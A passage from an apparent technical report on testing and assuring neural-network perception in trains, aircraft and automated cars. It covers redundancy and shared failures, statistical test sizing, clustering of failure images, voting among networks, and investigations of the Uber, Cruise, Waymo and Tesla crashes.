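Whether the system meets its target depends almost entirely on whether its six channels fail independently. The target allows the complete system to miss about one obstacle in 830,000. If one obstacle in 100,000 were of a kind that all six channels miss, such as a dark object on an unlit track, the hazard rate would be at least 8×10⁻⁷, eight times the target, even if the channels detected every other obstacle.

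Gleirscher and colleagues support the assumption in several ways. The channels of a pair have separate cameras, processors and power supplies, and use different image-processing methods or differently trained networks. Fog, snow or a sandstorm could blind both cameras, but Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect that its images have no discernible shapes or consist of white noise, and the train then stops.

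For the remaining errors they rely on their statistical test of independence. An algorithm finds the pixels that were essential to each channel's decision, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two channels' pixel patterns are related. This could expose two channels that use the same features. But two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss a dark object, and a test on ordinary images has little chance of revealing a joint failure that affects one obstacle in 100,000. To demonstrate the target directly, testers would need about 2.5 million independent obstacles without a joint miss. At two obstacles a day, a single train would need 3,400 years to meet that many, as in the table above. Butler and Finelli's objection to multi-version software therefore applies here too. Experiments that deliberately search for shared failures can find some of them much faster, but they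 don't measure how often such failures occur in service.

For a similar reason, the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as an argument only against random hardware faults. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore propose using ANSI/UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous products, which accounts for a network's systematic errors.

Combining the channels this way also causes more false alarms. If each of the six channels reported an obstacle in 2 per cent of images of clear track, independently of the others, at least one would do so in 11 per cent of images. At ten images a second, that is about one false alarm every second. Peleska and colleagues suggest that, once the channels have improved, a majority of the three pairs could decide instead. By the same arithmetic, each channel's miss rate would have to fall from 0.04 to about 0.025.

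### Why the Bremen method looks inside

The value of 0.04 still has to come from somewhere. Peleska and colleagues first describe a test that stays wholly outside the network. Testers run it on n independent images of obstacles and add a safety margin to the measured miss rate p̂:

true miss rate ≤ p̂ + 1/(2n) + z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 99.9 per cent confidence, z is 3.09. With a measured rate of 0.04 and a margin of 0.001, the test requires about 368,000 images, or ten times as many if the sample size is calculated with Hoeffding's inequality. Such a small margin is hard to justify when the design tolerates a miss rate of 0.1. A margin of 0.01 would require only about 3,800 images.

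They nevertheless consider the outside test insufficient, because a network may not group images the way people do. A person might choose a cow, a car and a fallen tree as three different obstacles, but the network might process two of them the same way and have learned nothing about a fourth kind that nobody thought of. They argue that nobody can show, without looking inside the network, that the test images have exercised all its relevant parts.

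They prefer a "grey-box" test, which uses the network's layers and weights to divide all possible images into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can be gradually changed into the other without altering the network's result along the way. Testers then draw random images until every known class has appeared at least once. They count how often the images fall into classes of missed obstacles and add an allowance for undiscovered classes.

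Working out how many images are needed is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector has to buy to get every card in a series. Peleska and colleagues give an example with ten types of obstacle, at most two on the track at once, and three classes for each combination and type of error. Covering all the classes takes 52,617 images on average. To be safe, they use five batches of 90,000 images, or 450,000 in total. The simulated miss rate is 2.0 per cent of all images, with an upper limit of about 2.1 per cent. Half the images show clear track, so the miss rate among images with an obstacle is about 4 per cent.

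All these inputs are invented, because no public collection of railway obstacle images existed at the time. Peleska and colleagues tried the division into classes only on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Their work therefore shows how much effort such a test might take, but it provides no measured miss rate for a train.

Peleska and colleagues' allowance for undiscovered classes is also not entirely new, since the zero-failure rule gives nearly the same figure. In their simulation, a class that accounts for one image in 10,000 appears in every batch, while a class ten times rarer can be absent from a batch. They conclude that any undiscovered class accounts for at most one image in 100,000. The zero-failure rule gives three divided by 450,000, or about one in 150,000. Testers need to look inside the network only to recognise that an image belongs to a new class. Peleska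 and colleagues consider a class this rare negligible, which is right for one channel with a miss rate of 4 per cent but not for the whole train if all six channels miss that class.

Their objection to the outside test is only partly convincing. If the images are a random sample of what the camera will see in service, the statistical limit holds whatever happens inside the network, so testers don't need to check which parts of it the images have exercised. The objection matters when testers pick the images themselves, as they have to for rare obstacles. But the grey-box test has the same weakness, because it estimates how common each class is from the same images. If those images include too few night scenes, the classes that matter at night will look rarer than they are.

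Looking inside a network can also show when it reaches a correct answer for the wrong reason, which ANSI/UL 4600 counts as a misclassification during validation. Peleska and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a hat only because there is a face underneath, and so might miss a hat on a table. Counting right and wrong outputs would not reveal this until the test included a hat without a face.

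Peleska and colleagues also discuss a shortcut, proposed by Shi and colleagues, for measuring very low miss rates. Testers start with a loose definition of failure that many images meet, measure what share of those images meet a stricter definition, and repeat until they reach real failures. A probability of one in a million can then be measured as the product of six steps of one in ten, each of which takes far fewer images. Peleska and colleagues reject the method partly because it ignores the network's structure and partly because their design doesn't need such low rates from a single channel. The method also doesn't make the images more representative.

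### Weak regions and the wrong mix

In the following invented example, testers run the sign detector on 30,000 images, and the average does not show a region where the detector performs poorly. The last column applies Pai's confirmation rule, assuming that misses are independent within each condition.

| Condition | Images | Miss rate per image | Signs not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 24,000 | 0.05 | 5×10⁻⁷ |
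| Wet day | 4,500 | 0.12 | 1.6×10⁻⁴ |
| Dry night | 1,200 | 0.25 | 0.014 |
| Wet night | 300 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| All conditions | 30,000 | 0.074 | 0.007 |

The average miss rate of 0.074 is below the limit of 0.1, and the test uses more than the 26,400 images that Pai's calculation requires. But the system fails to confirm 0.7 per cent of signs, 36 times the permitted share. Wet nights account for 1 per cent of the images but about 92 per cent of the unconfirmed signs. The average miss rate does not show that the warning system is almost useless on wet nights.

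Counting whole encounters would quickly reveal this network's failures, because about 105 of 15,000 signs would go unconfirmed. But the encounter test also averages over conditions. If 1 per cent of the encounters take place on wet nights, a failure-free test of 15,000 includes only 150 wet-night encounters. By the zero-failure rule, these support only the claim that the failure rate on wet nights is below about 2 per cent, which is 100 times the target. An airline with many night flights to rainy airports would have little reason to rely on the overall result.

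The other main weakness is a test set that does not match the conditions in service. Suppose the system moves to an airport where wet nights account for 5 per cent of encounters instead of 1 per cent, and dry days for correspondingly less. The average miss rate rises from 0.074 to 0.096, which still meets the limit of 0.1, but the share of unconfirmed signs rises from 0.7 to 3.4 per cent. More test images with the old mix would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong average, because Hoeffding's inequality and the zero-failure rule account for random sampling error but not for a sample drawn from the wrong conditions.

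Pai therefore requires a representative sample for the calculation and wants developers to describe the operating domain carefully, including abnormal and extreme images. The miss rate also needs a stated period over which the mix of conditions is likely to stay stable, because new lighting at an airport or a change in flight times would be enough to alter that mix.

If testers record the conditions of each image, they can correct for a known difference between the mix of conditions in the test and in service. They multiply the miss rate in each condition by that condition's share in service and add up the results, as in the calculation for the rainy airport. Software engineers call a description of these shares an operational profile. Pai cites 2023 work by Dong and colleagues that builds reliability measures for image classifiers on such profiles, and a 2024 method by Scheerer and colleagues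 for calculating a lower limit on a network's reliability. Both start from data on a trained network, whereas Pai starts from the safety target, so the approaches could complement each other.

The correction works only if the test contains enough images from each condition. To show a failure rate below 2×10⁻⁴ on wet nights, testers need 15,000 wet-night encounters. If these make up 1 per cent of encounters in ordinary traffic, testers would have to record 1.5 million encounters to collect enough. They can avoid most of that work by recording on wet nights, but only if they already suspect that rain and darkness matter. If the network's weakness were faded paint under yellow floodlights, those encounters would be scattered among the dry nights, and the table would have no row for them.

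## Experiments that search for causes and shared failures

Testers can use experiments to look for weaknesses they do not suspect, such as errors on faded paint under yellow floodlights. Some experiments vary the conditions until the output goes wrong. Others sort the images on which a network has failed by what they have in common. Even if the cause remains unknown, a second network may provide protection, but only if it gets those images right. Testers can check this by running both networks on the same images.

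### Searching for triggers in a simulator

A search needs a list of conditions to vary. CV-HAZOP, a method that Zendel and colleagues introduced in 2015, produces a general list. It applies HAZOP guidewords to the light sources in a scene, the air, the objects and the camera. For example, applying "More" to the intensity of a light suggests an overexposed image. Testers can then check whether their images include each condition. Because the list is meant for computer vision in general, it does not show which conditions matter most for a particular network.

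In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center and Boeing investigate this for a network used to steer an aircraft along a runway. Like the runway networks that Paul and colleagues analyse, it estimates the aircraft's position and heading, in this case from a wing camera's images. A simple controller turns these estimates into steering commands. The X-Plane flight simulator supplies the images and simulates the aircraft's motion.

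He and colleagues judge the network's misestimates by their effect on the aircraft. A run fails if the aircraft strays too far from the centre line. Their tool, SYSAI, runs the simulator with certain settings, records the greatest distance from the line, and updates a statistical model that predicts the result for untried settings. It then selects the settings that would add most to the model, especially near the boundary between safe and unsafe runs. This takes far fewer runs than trying every combination.

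One experiment varied the camera's brightness and contrast, with 1,500 images per run. In most of the failed runs, the aircraft veered left and ended up on the grass. The boundary between good and poor performance was not a straight line, so a tester who varied brightness and contrast one at a time could miss dangerous combinations.

In another experiment, they placed a black square of 10 pixels on the image to represent dirt or an insect on the lens. The square made little difference in most positions, but near the horizon or the aircraft's front wheel it greatly increased the distance from the centre line. A single FMEA row for "dirt on the lens" would hide the effect of position.

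The most surprising trigger appeared when He and colleagues changed the time of day. The developers had trained the network on images from 9 a.m., and the aircraft usually stayed close enough to the line until about 1 p.m. After that, the success rate dropped sharply, which the researchers attribute to the shadow that part of the wing casts on the runway in the afternoon. An analyst would probably think of darkness but could easily overlook the shadow of the aircraft's own wing.

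The shadow is a plausible explanation, but the direction of the sunlight also changes in the afternoon. A run at the same hour without the shadow would distinguish between the two explanations. In another failed run, the aircraft never left the start of the runway because its engine had run out of fuel. Someone has to look at the results, because a search that records only success or failure would count this run as a failure of the network.

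The share of failed runs in the search also does not measure how often the network will fail in service, because SYSAI deliberately tries many settings near the safety boundary. To calculate a failure rate with Pai's formula, an engineer would still need to know how often each combination of light, shadow and dirt occurs at real airports. The search can only vary what the simulator can represent. If the simulator always draws fresh runway markings, the search will never reveal a problem with faded ones.

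### Sorting failures by what the images show

When a network has failed on hundreds of test images, engineers can search those images for common causes. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) propose a method for this, called SAFE, in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*. They developed it with IEE Sensing, a car sensor supplier, and tested it mainly on networks that monitor drivers.

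SAFE uses a second network, pretrained on ImageNet (a large public collection of photographs), to describe each failure image with 512 numbers. These numbers represent visual features such as edges and shapes. The software reduces them to 256 numbers and groups images with similar numbers. An engineer then looks at five images from each group and tries to work out what they share. The method is black-box only with respect to the network under test, because it uses the internals of the second network.

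HUDD, an earlier method by the same researchers, analyzes the internals of the network under test. For each failure image, it calculates how much each neuron contributed to the wrong output, producing a heatmap for each layer. It then groups images with similar heatmaps. One might expect HUDD to find more causes because it uses information about what influenced the wrong output.

To compare the methods, Attaoui and colleagues used simulated faces whose exact eye and head directions they knew. They listed values at which errors seemed likely. Some were gaze angles near the border between two labels, such as "top left" and "middle left", and others were extreme head positions that hide part of the face. A group of failure images covered one of these values if the group's average was close to that value and its variance in the same parameter was less than half the variance across all failure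 images.

| What the network recognises | Groups found by SAFE | Groups found by HUDD | Suspect values covered by SAFE | Suspect values covered by HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of gaze | 25 | 16 | 92% | 71% |
| Whether the eyes are open | 26 | 14 | 64% | 50% |
| Position of the head | 24 | 17 | 80% | 60% |

The figures for SAFE are medians over ten separately trained versions of each network. HUDD ran only once per network because it takes so long.

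By this measure, SAFE, the outside method, found more, but the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage. SAFE formed more groups for all three networks, which gave it more chances to cover each value. For the network that checks whether the eyes are open, both methods covered every suspect value for the two most relevant measurements, how far the eye is open and how far the eyelid covers the pupil. SAFE's advantage there comes from gaze angles and head positions, which matter less for this task.

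SAFE's practical advantages are clearer. It took at most three and a half minutes to describe the images, while HUDD took up to 65 minutes to calculate its heatmaps. For the gaze network, SAFE needed 74 megabytes of memory and HUDD needed almost 79 gigabytes. SAFE also works when a car maker has bought a network from a supplier and cannot access its internals.

Both methods rely on a person to name the cause. In a test with 19 doctoral students, 89 per cent of the answers were correct when the students saw five images from a group, and 74 per cent when they saw 15. The difference may be due to chance, but seeing more images did not help much. The students chose from a list of possible answers, which an engineer facing an unknown failure would not have, so the success rate in practice could be lower.

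Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, ran a stricter test using failures with known causes. They took images that a network had processed correctly and altered them until it failed. They drew masks, sunglasses or hands over faces, and blurred, darkened or shrank images. For a network that checks who is sitting in a car, they placed unfamiliar objects, such as a washing machine, on the back seat.

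They then compared 99 combinations of techniques for describing and grouping the images. Their main measure was purity, the share of images in a group that have the group's most common known cause. A group of eight masked faces and two blurred images has a purity of 80 per cent.

Combinations that used a ready-made network without further training had a median purity of 80 per cent. The median was 65 per cent for combinations based on heatmaps or on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The higher purity seems to come from the features learned from ImageNet, not just from treating the network under test as a black box, since the autoencoder combinations did that too. Purity fell when Attaoui and colleagues trained the ready-made networks further on ordinary images from each task, probably because the networks lost features that helped them to recognise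 the added objects and disturbances.

The best techniques produced groups in which, on average, 94.3 per cent of the images had the same cause (the group's purity), and they captured 96.7 per cent of the causes. They also worked for causes behind fewer than 10 per cent of the failures. These results are strong, but the test favours methods that group images by appearance, because a mask or a blurred face is easy to see. If a network reacts to a faint texture that people do not notice, the failure images may have nothing obvious in common. The purity calculation also leaves out groups that contain only the network's original failures, whose true causes nobody knows for certain.

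A feature shared by the failure images may have nothing to do with the failure. Suppose a group of these images shows child seats with bags in them. The engineer should check how often the network classifies such seats correctly before concluding that the bags cause the errors. If they do, the hazard analysis can show how dangerous the resulting errors are. Attaoui and colleagues consider objects in child seats common but not dangerous, because they lead to false alarms, whereas an error about the driver's gaze can hide that the driver is not watching the road.

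Grouping failures can also guide retraining. Attaoui and colleagues used SAFE to select new training images that resembled the failures. Retraining on these images raised the head-position network's accuracy from 44.1 to 69.6 per cent, while retraining on randomly chosen new images raised it to 66.3 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the additional data, and using the failure groups to select images added about three percentage points.

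### The traffic cone and the helicopter

Daedalean's aircraft detector mistook traffic cones for helicopters. Cima and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data, which included pictures of R66 helicopters. The rotor of an R66 sits on a triangular part that looks like a cone, and the network may have learned to treat this shape as a sign of a helicopter.

A tester can investigate such an explanation using only the network's outputs. The tester covers a small part of the image, records how much the probability of "helicopter" falls, and repeats this across the whole image. The resulting saliency map shows which parts influenced the output most. If covering the part below the rotor caused the largest drop in many pictures of R66 helicopters, this would support the explanation. Other methods calculate saliency maps from the network's internals.

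These maps can be misleading. Cima and colleagues cite 2018 research that found that some widely used methods produce maps that don't depend on the network's weights or its training data. Such a map may only trace the outlines in the picture, and a person who already suspects the rotor mount may see confirmation in it. To guard against this, Cima and colleagues suggest comparing the map with one from an untrained network. If the two look alike, the map is not evidence of what the network has learned.

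Even a reliable map would leave some doubt about the cones. Developers could test the explanation more directly by retraining the network without the R66 pictures, or with many pictures of cones, and seeing whether the false detections disappear. They might reasonably add pictures of cones anyway, since this takes little effort and could solve the problem even if the explanation is wrong.

Missed aircraft are harder to investigate. Cima and colleagues point out that many methods for explaining outputs start from a detection. These methods look for the parts of the image that caused the detection, so they have no starting point when the network misses an aircraft. Testers can avoid part of this difficulty by grouping the missed aircraft by appearance, provided they know which images contain an aircraft.

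### Two sign detectors and a monitor

A second network could compensate for weaknesses that none of these searches has found. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) built a two-network system to detect airport signs. They aimed to meet the requirements of assurance level C with networks that each meet only those of the less strict level D.

They made the networks as different as they could:

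| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
| Layers in the main part | 19 | 50 |
| Method | finds and classifies signs in one step | first proposes regions, then classifies them |
| Programming environment | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people developed the two networks, and the team kept the image collections in separate repositories so that no images could pass between them by accident.

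A monitor compares the two networks' outputs for each image. If the classes match and the boxes overlap with an intersection over union of at least 0.32, the monitor passes on the first network's output. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid.

Dmitriev and colleagues chose a minimum overlap of 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time. They measured how much the two networks' boxes overlapped on the FlightGear test images, found an average of 0.66, and fitted a beta distribution (a curve for values between 0 and 1) to the results. According to this curve, about 2 per cent of overlaps are below 0.32. A minimum of 0.39 would still let 95 per cent through, but the lower minimum allows for images that the monitor blocks because the classes differ.

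The threshold therefore depends on how often the operator can accept a blocked output, and it does not show how often an output that passes is correct. It is also quite loose, since two boxes of the same size still pass if one is shifted sideways by half its width. In their earlier project with a single network, Dmitriev and colleagues counted a detection as correct only if its overlap with the true box was greater than 0.5.

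A limit on how closely two networks' boxes must agree cannot replace a limit on how accurate each box must be. Suppose one network places its box too far left by 30 per cent of the sign's width, and the other places its box too far right by the same amount. Each box has an overlap of 0.54 with the true box, so both would count as correct under the earlier rule. But their overlap with each other is only 0.25, so the monitor blocks them. If both networks instead place their boxes a full width too far left, the boxes coincide and the monitor accepts them, although neither overlaps the sign.

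As with Paul and colleagues' three runway networks, the comparison reveals an error only if the networks disagree. If both label a No Entry sign as an information sign, or both miss it, the monitor does not detect the error.

The sign system returns a valid sign only when both networks agree, whereas Gleirscher and colleagues' train stops if either channel reports an obstacle. Requiring agreement prevents many false detections but can also suppress a correct one. This could be the wrong choice for a system meant to warn pilots about No Entry signs, unless the aircraft responds to the invalid output. The crew could receive a message that the system is uncertain, but a message for every blocked image would interrupt them too often. At ten images a second, blocking 5 per cent of them would mean an interruption every two seconds on average while a sign is in view.

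The measured availability may not carry over to a real airport either. All the images used to set the threshold came from FlightGear, the simulator used to train the first network. The second network was trained on X-Plane images, so its boxes may have been less accurate on this test. Real camera images would differ from both networks' training images, so the boxes could overlap more or less than they did in the simulator.

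Using different simulators reduces the risk that both networks learn the same quirk of computer-generated images. However, both image collections follow the same written requirements, which specify signs at three American airports, in fair weather, rain, snow and fog, at four times of day from dawn to dusk, and at distances of 10 to 16 metres. Anything missing from these requirements may be missing from both collections. The system that Pai analyses needs to detect signs up to 85 metres away. Two networks trained only on signs within 16 metres might both fail at that distance, however much their designs differ.

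Dmitriev and colleagues do not report how often both networks were wrong on the same image, and their test could hardly have measured it. The second network achieved an average precision of 100 per cent on its own test images, and the first had exceeded 99 per cent in the earlier project, so there were very few errors to compare. The earlier project had set aside about 150 simulated images for testing. Finding no shared errors on 150 images would show only that the networks' joint error rate is probably below 2 per cent.

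### How often networks fail together

A larger experiment with road signs offers better evidence on shared failures. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, trained three networks of different designs on the same German traffic-sign images. They used half of the 12,630 test images to set each network's voting weight and the other half to test the combined system.

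They also used an FMEA to grade the severity of each possible confusion between two signs. Mistaking a pedestrian crossing sign for a school crossing sign poses no safety risk, while mistaking a speed limit of 30 for one of 80 is severe. A network's risk score counts a severe error ten times as much as a minor one, and they give more weight to networks with lower scores.

In a majority vote, the system accepts a class if at least two networks choose it. If all three disagree, it uses AlexNet's answer, although AlexNet is the least accurate of the three. In a weighted soft vote, each network assigns a probability to every class. The system multiplies each probability by that network's weight, adds the results for each class and chooses the class with the highest total. Gao and colleagues later repeated the test with a new random division of the images.

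| System | Signs classified correctly, first test | Severe errors, first test | Severe errors, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.2% | 45 | 33 |
| VGG16 | 97.4% | 20 | 20 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.1% | 17 | 16 |
| Majority vote | 97.9% | 17 | 16 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.4% | 11 | 14 |

The majority vote did not make fewer severe errors than the best single network in either test. The weighted soft vote did better, but its advantage shrank from six images in the first test to two in the second, out of about 6,300 each time, so the improvement is less certain than the first result suggests.

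These results also give a rough estimate of how often the networks fail together. A majority vote is wrong only if at least two of the three networks are wrong, because either two choose the same wrong class or all three choose different classes, of which at most one can be right. In the first test, the majority vote was wrong on 2.12 per cent of the images, or about 134, so at least two networks were wrong on each of these.

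The three networks had error rates of 5.83, 2.63 and 1.87 per cent. If their errors were independent, there would be about 19 images that at least two of them got wrong. This estimate comes from multiplying the rates for each pair and correcting for images that all three get wrong. The actual number was at least seven times as high.

This is a minimum, because the vote can also be right when two networks are wrong. If they choose different wrong classes and AlexNet is right, the system uses AlexNet's answer. Shared errors are to be expected, since all three networks learned from the same images and some signs are probably too dark or blurred for any of them. Networks trained on separate data, like the two airport sign detectors, may share fewer errors. But the result shows that it is unsafe to multiply error rates merely because the networks have different designs.

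The choice of weights can also remove the benefit of having several networks. EfficientNetB0 received a weight of 0.573, more than the other two combined, so its prediction would always decide the result if each network cast a single weighted vote. With a soft vote, the other two networks can still override EfficientNetB0 when its confidence is low and theirs is high.

Gao and colleagues also tested the system on images with small pixel changes calculated to mislead the networks. Under one strong attack, EfficientNetB0 made 118 severe errors, the majority vote 338 and the weighted soft vote 48. The majority vote did poorly partly because it uses AlexNet's answer when all three networks disagree, and AlexNet alone made 539 severe errors. With weighting, the system made far fewer of the most dangerous confusions but still misread almost 38 per cent of the signs.

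In principle, testers could easily measure the shared failures of the two airport sign detectors directly. They would run both networks on the same labelled images and count how often both are wrong in a way that the monitor accepts. The count would include signs that both miss, but not cases in which they return different wrong classes. The rate cannot be higher than the better network's error rate, and it will be close to that rate if the other network shares nearly all of those errors.

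Such errors may be too rare to appear in a random test, so testers could also look for them with a tool like SYSAI. It would search for combinations of light, fog and distance at which both networks fail and still agree, rather than settings that make one network fail. If it found such a region, the developers could add training images from it or exclude those conditions from the operating domain. An unsuccessful search would be weaker evidence, because the simulator might not reproduce the conditions that cause both networks to fail.

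## What accidents and recalls show about the failure modes

Accidents on public roads reveal errors that developers missed in tests and simulations. They also show how the rest of the vehicle responded to a wrong output, which testers cannot learn by scoring a network on its own. The best-documented cases involve automated cars in the United States. Investigators there examine the whole perception system, which combines several sensors with tracking software, and their reports seldom trace an error to a particular network.

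### Tempe: a pedestrian without a history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. But the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

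Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class. For example, it assumed a vehicle would continue along its lane. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions. An object in the class "other" had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was. The car was in the right-hand lane, and the woman was approaching that lane from the left.

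| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
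| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

An FMEA would probably have listed both the misclassification and the flickering. But the analyst might have considered them fairly harmless, since a car has to avoid vehicles and cyclists too. The errors became dangerous because the prediction software discarded the earlier positions, which a list of the perception system's outputs would not show.

Keeping the same wrong class throughout might not have saved the pedestrian. When the system briefly kept the class "vehicle" or "bicycle", the software predicted that she would follow the left lane. A longer record of her positions might have corrected this prediction by showing that she was moving sideways. The correct class would have helped more, because the software could predict that a person was crossing away from a crosswalk if it had tracked them as a pedestrian throughout.

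When the system first labelled the pedestrian a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact and could still have stopped in time. It needed about 42 metres to stop within the limits Uber had set for automatic braking, ignoring any delay in the system. The software detected the danger 1.4 seconds later, when only about 22 metres remained.

The software then suppressed braking for one second, as it was designed to do when avoiding a collision required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed. The delay was meant to let the software check the hazard or the operator take over. If the car still could not avoid the collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, but did not brake hard just to reduce the impact. The operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone, looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 63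 km/h.

Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. A precaution against false detections therefore slowed the response to a real person. An FMEA that lists false detection and misclassification in separate rows can easily miss this connection.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Assuming ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

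The NTSB accepts that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. But it says Uber should have expected identification errors and provided more protection against them, including better supervision of its operators. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, whatever the reason for the change.

### San Francisco: the wrong kind of collision

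On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over, dragging her six metres.

The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise, which published the analysis with redactions (Cruise, 2024). Exponent attributes the car's second movement to an error in the pedestrian's tracked position, which caused the collision software to classify the collision as a side impact. The car therefore pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the location as an acceptable place to stop.

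The car had also classified the pedestrian only intermittently in the last two seconds before the impact, much as in Tempe. Exponent found that this flickering did not contribute to the car's response after the collision. Cruise's collision software distinguished only between large objects such as vehicles and everything else, and it treated every unclassified object as a vulnerable person. Unlike Cruise's collision software, the prediction software in Tempe depended on the exact class, which is why flickering contributed to a death there. Exponent's finding does not rule out that flickering delayed the Cruise car's braking before the impact.

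Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the car behaved as if it had forgotten the pedestrian. The system dropped her track two seconds before the impact and last identified her correctly 0.3 seconds before it. The car braked because it detected "occupied space" ahead, without identifying what occupied it. This is a useful safeguard against misclassification, but the car requested braking only 0.25 seconds before the impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, when she landed in its lane. Exponent adds that a human driver would probably not have avoided her either.

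Misestimation includes errors in position, and an analyst who asks how such an error affects collision avoidance will trace its effect only as far as the impact. Cruise's car used the position again after the impact, to decide whether to stay put or pull over. This second use needs its own row in the FMEA, because a position error that barely affects braking can greatly change what the car does after the impact.

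The table would also need a row for a person missed under the car. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the system briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because a check on its wheels, which could not recognise a person, detected that one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

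Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 driving systems after a pedestrian crash. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, states that the software "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision". Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* quotes the company's estimate that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Testers would need to drive about 30 million miles without such a collision to show with 95 per cent confidence that it happens less than once every 10 million miles. An analyst could have found the problem much sooner by asking what the car would do if it had just hit someone and had the person's position wrong.

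### Phoenix: a pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, a driverless Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, while pulling over at low speed. It had no passengers, and nobody was hurt. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 driving systems, the company lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the surface on which the car could drive.
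- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
- There was no other object near the pole that the car would have avoided.

A fault tree would put these four conditions under an AND gate, which requires all of them at once. Only the low damage score is a perception error. Waymo does not define the score, but judging by its name, it seems to estimate how much damage a collision with the object would cause. If so, the system detected the pole and may have classified it correctly, but misestimated one of its properties. An analyst who considered only position, size, distance and speed would have missed this error. To include it, the specification would have to list the damage score as an output and state what score a pole should have.

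The four conditions are related, so multiplying their probabilities would underestimate the chance of a collision. In an alley with poles inside the road boundary and no hard edges on the map, every attempt to pull over could bring the car close to a pole. The blog post *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024) suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without difficulty. Tests of normal driving there might therefore not have revealed the problem. The post also raises the question of how a low damage score for utility poles could have passed peer review, simulation and road testing.

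Waymo changed both the software and the map. A correct map could have protected the car even if the damage score was wrong, and a correct lane edge might have kept Cruise's car from moving. In both cases, the map was wrong where perception failed.

### Missed vehicles in poor visibility

A more recent investigation concerns ordinary missed detections by Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver assistance system that needs a driver to supervise it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path", a failure that would be among the first entries in any FMEA of such a system.

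The alleged defect is in the monitoring software that Tesla had added to detect when poor visibility impaired the cameras and to warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect the problem, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. As with Daedalean's traffic detector, a loss of detection is more dangerous when there is no warning, because the driver then has little reason to expect that the car has missed the vehicle ahead.

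Tesla's own analysis suggests that a later update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company does not claim that the update would have made a difference in the other six.

NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026 but had not yet decided whether the system was defective. In July it sent Tesla questions that closely follow the failure modes (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It asked for the greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects and for the accuracy of its relative speed measurements, with separate answers for clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver. All of these can be measured from outside the system, but NHTSA also asked for design documents and internal messages, which may help to explain the results.

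### Dangers that the car had recognised

Other recalls show how hard it can be to separate a perception error from a bad decision. Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). According to Waymo, the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

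Waymo explicitly attributes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 to perception. The cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, but Waymo does not say whether perception was the cause. A construction zone is harder to define than a single object. A car could detect every cone correctly and still fail to conclude that together they close the lane.

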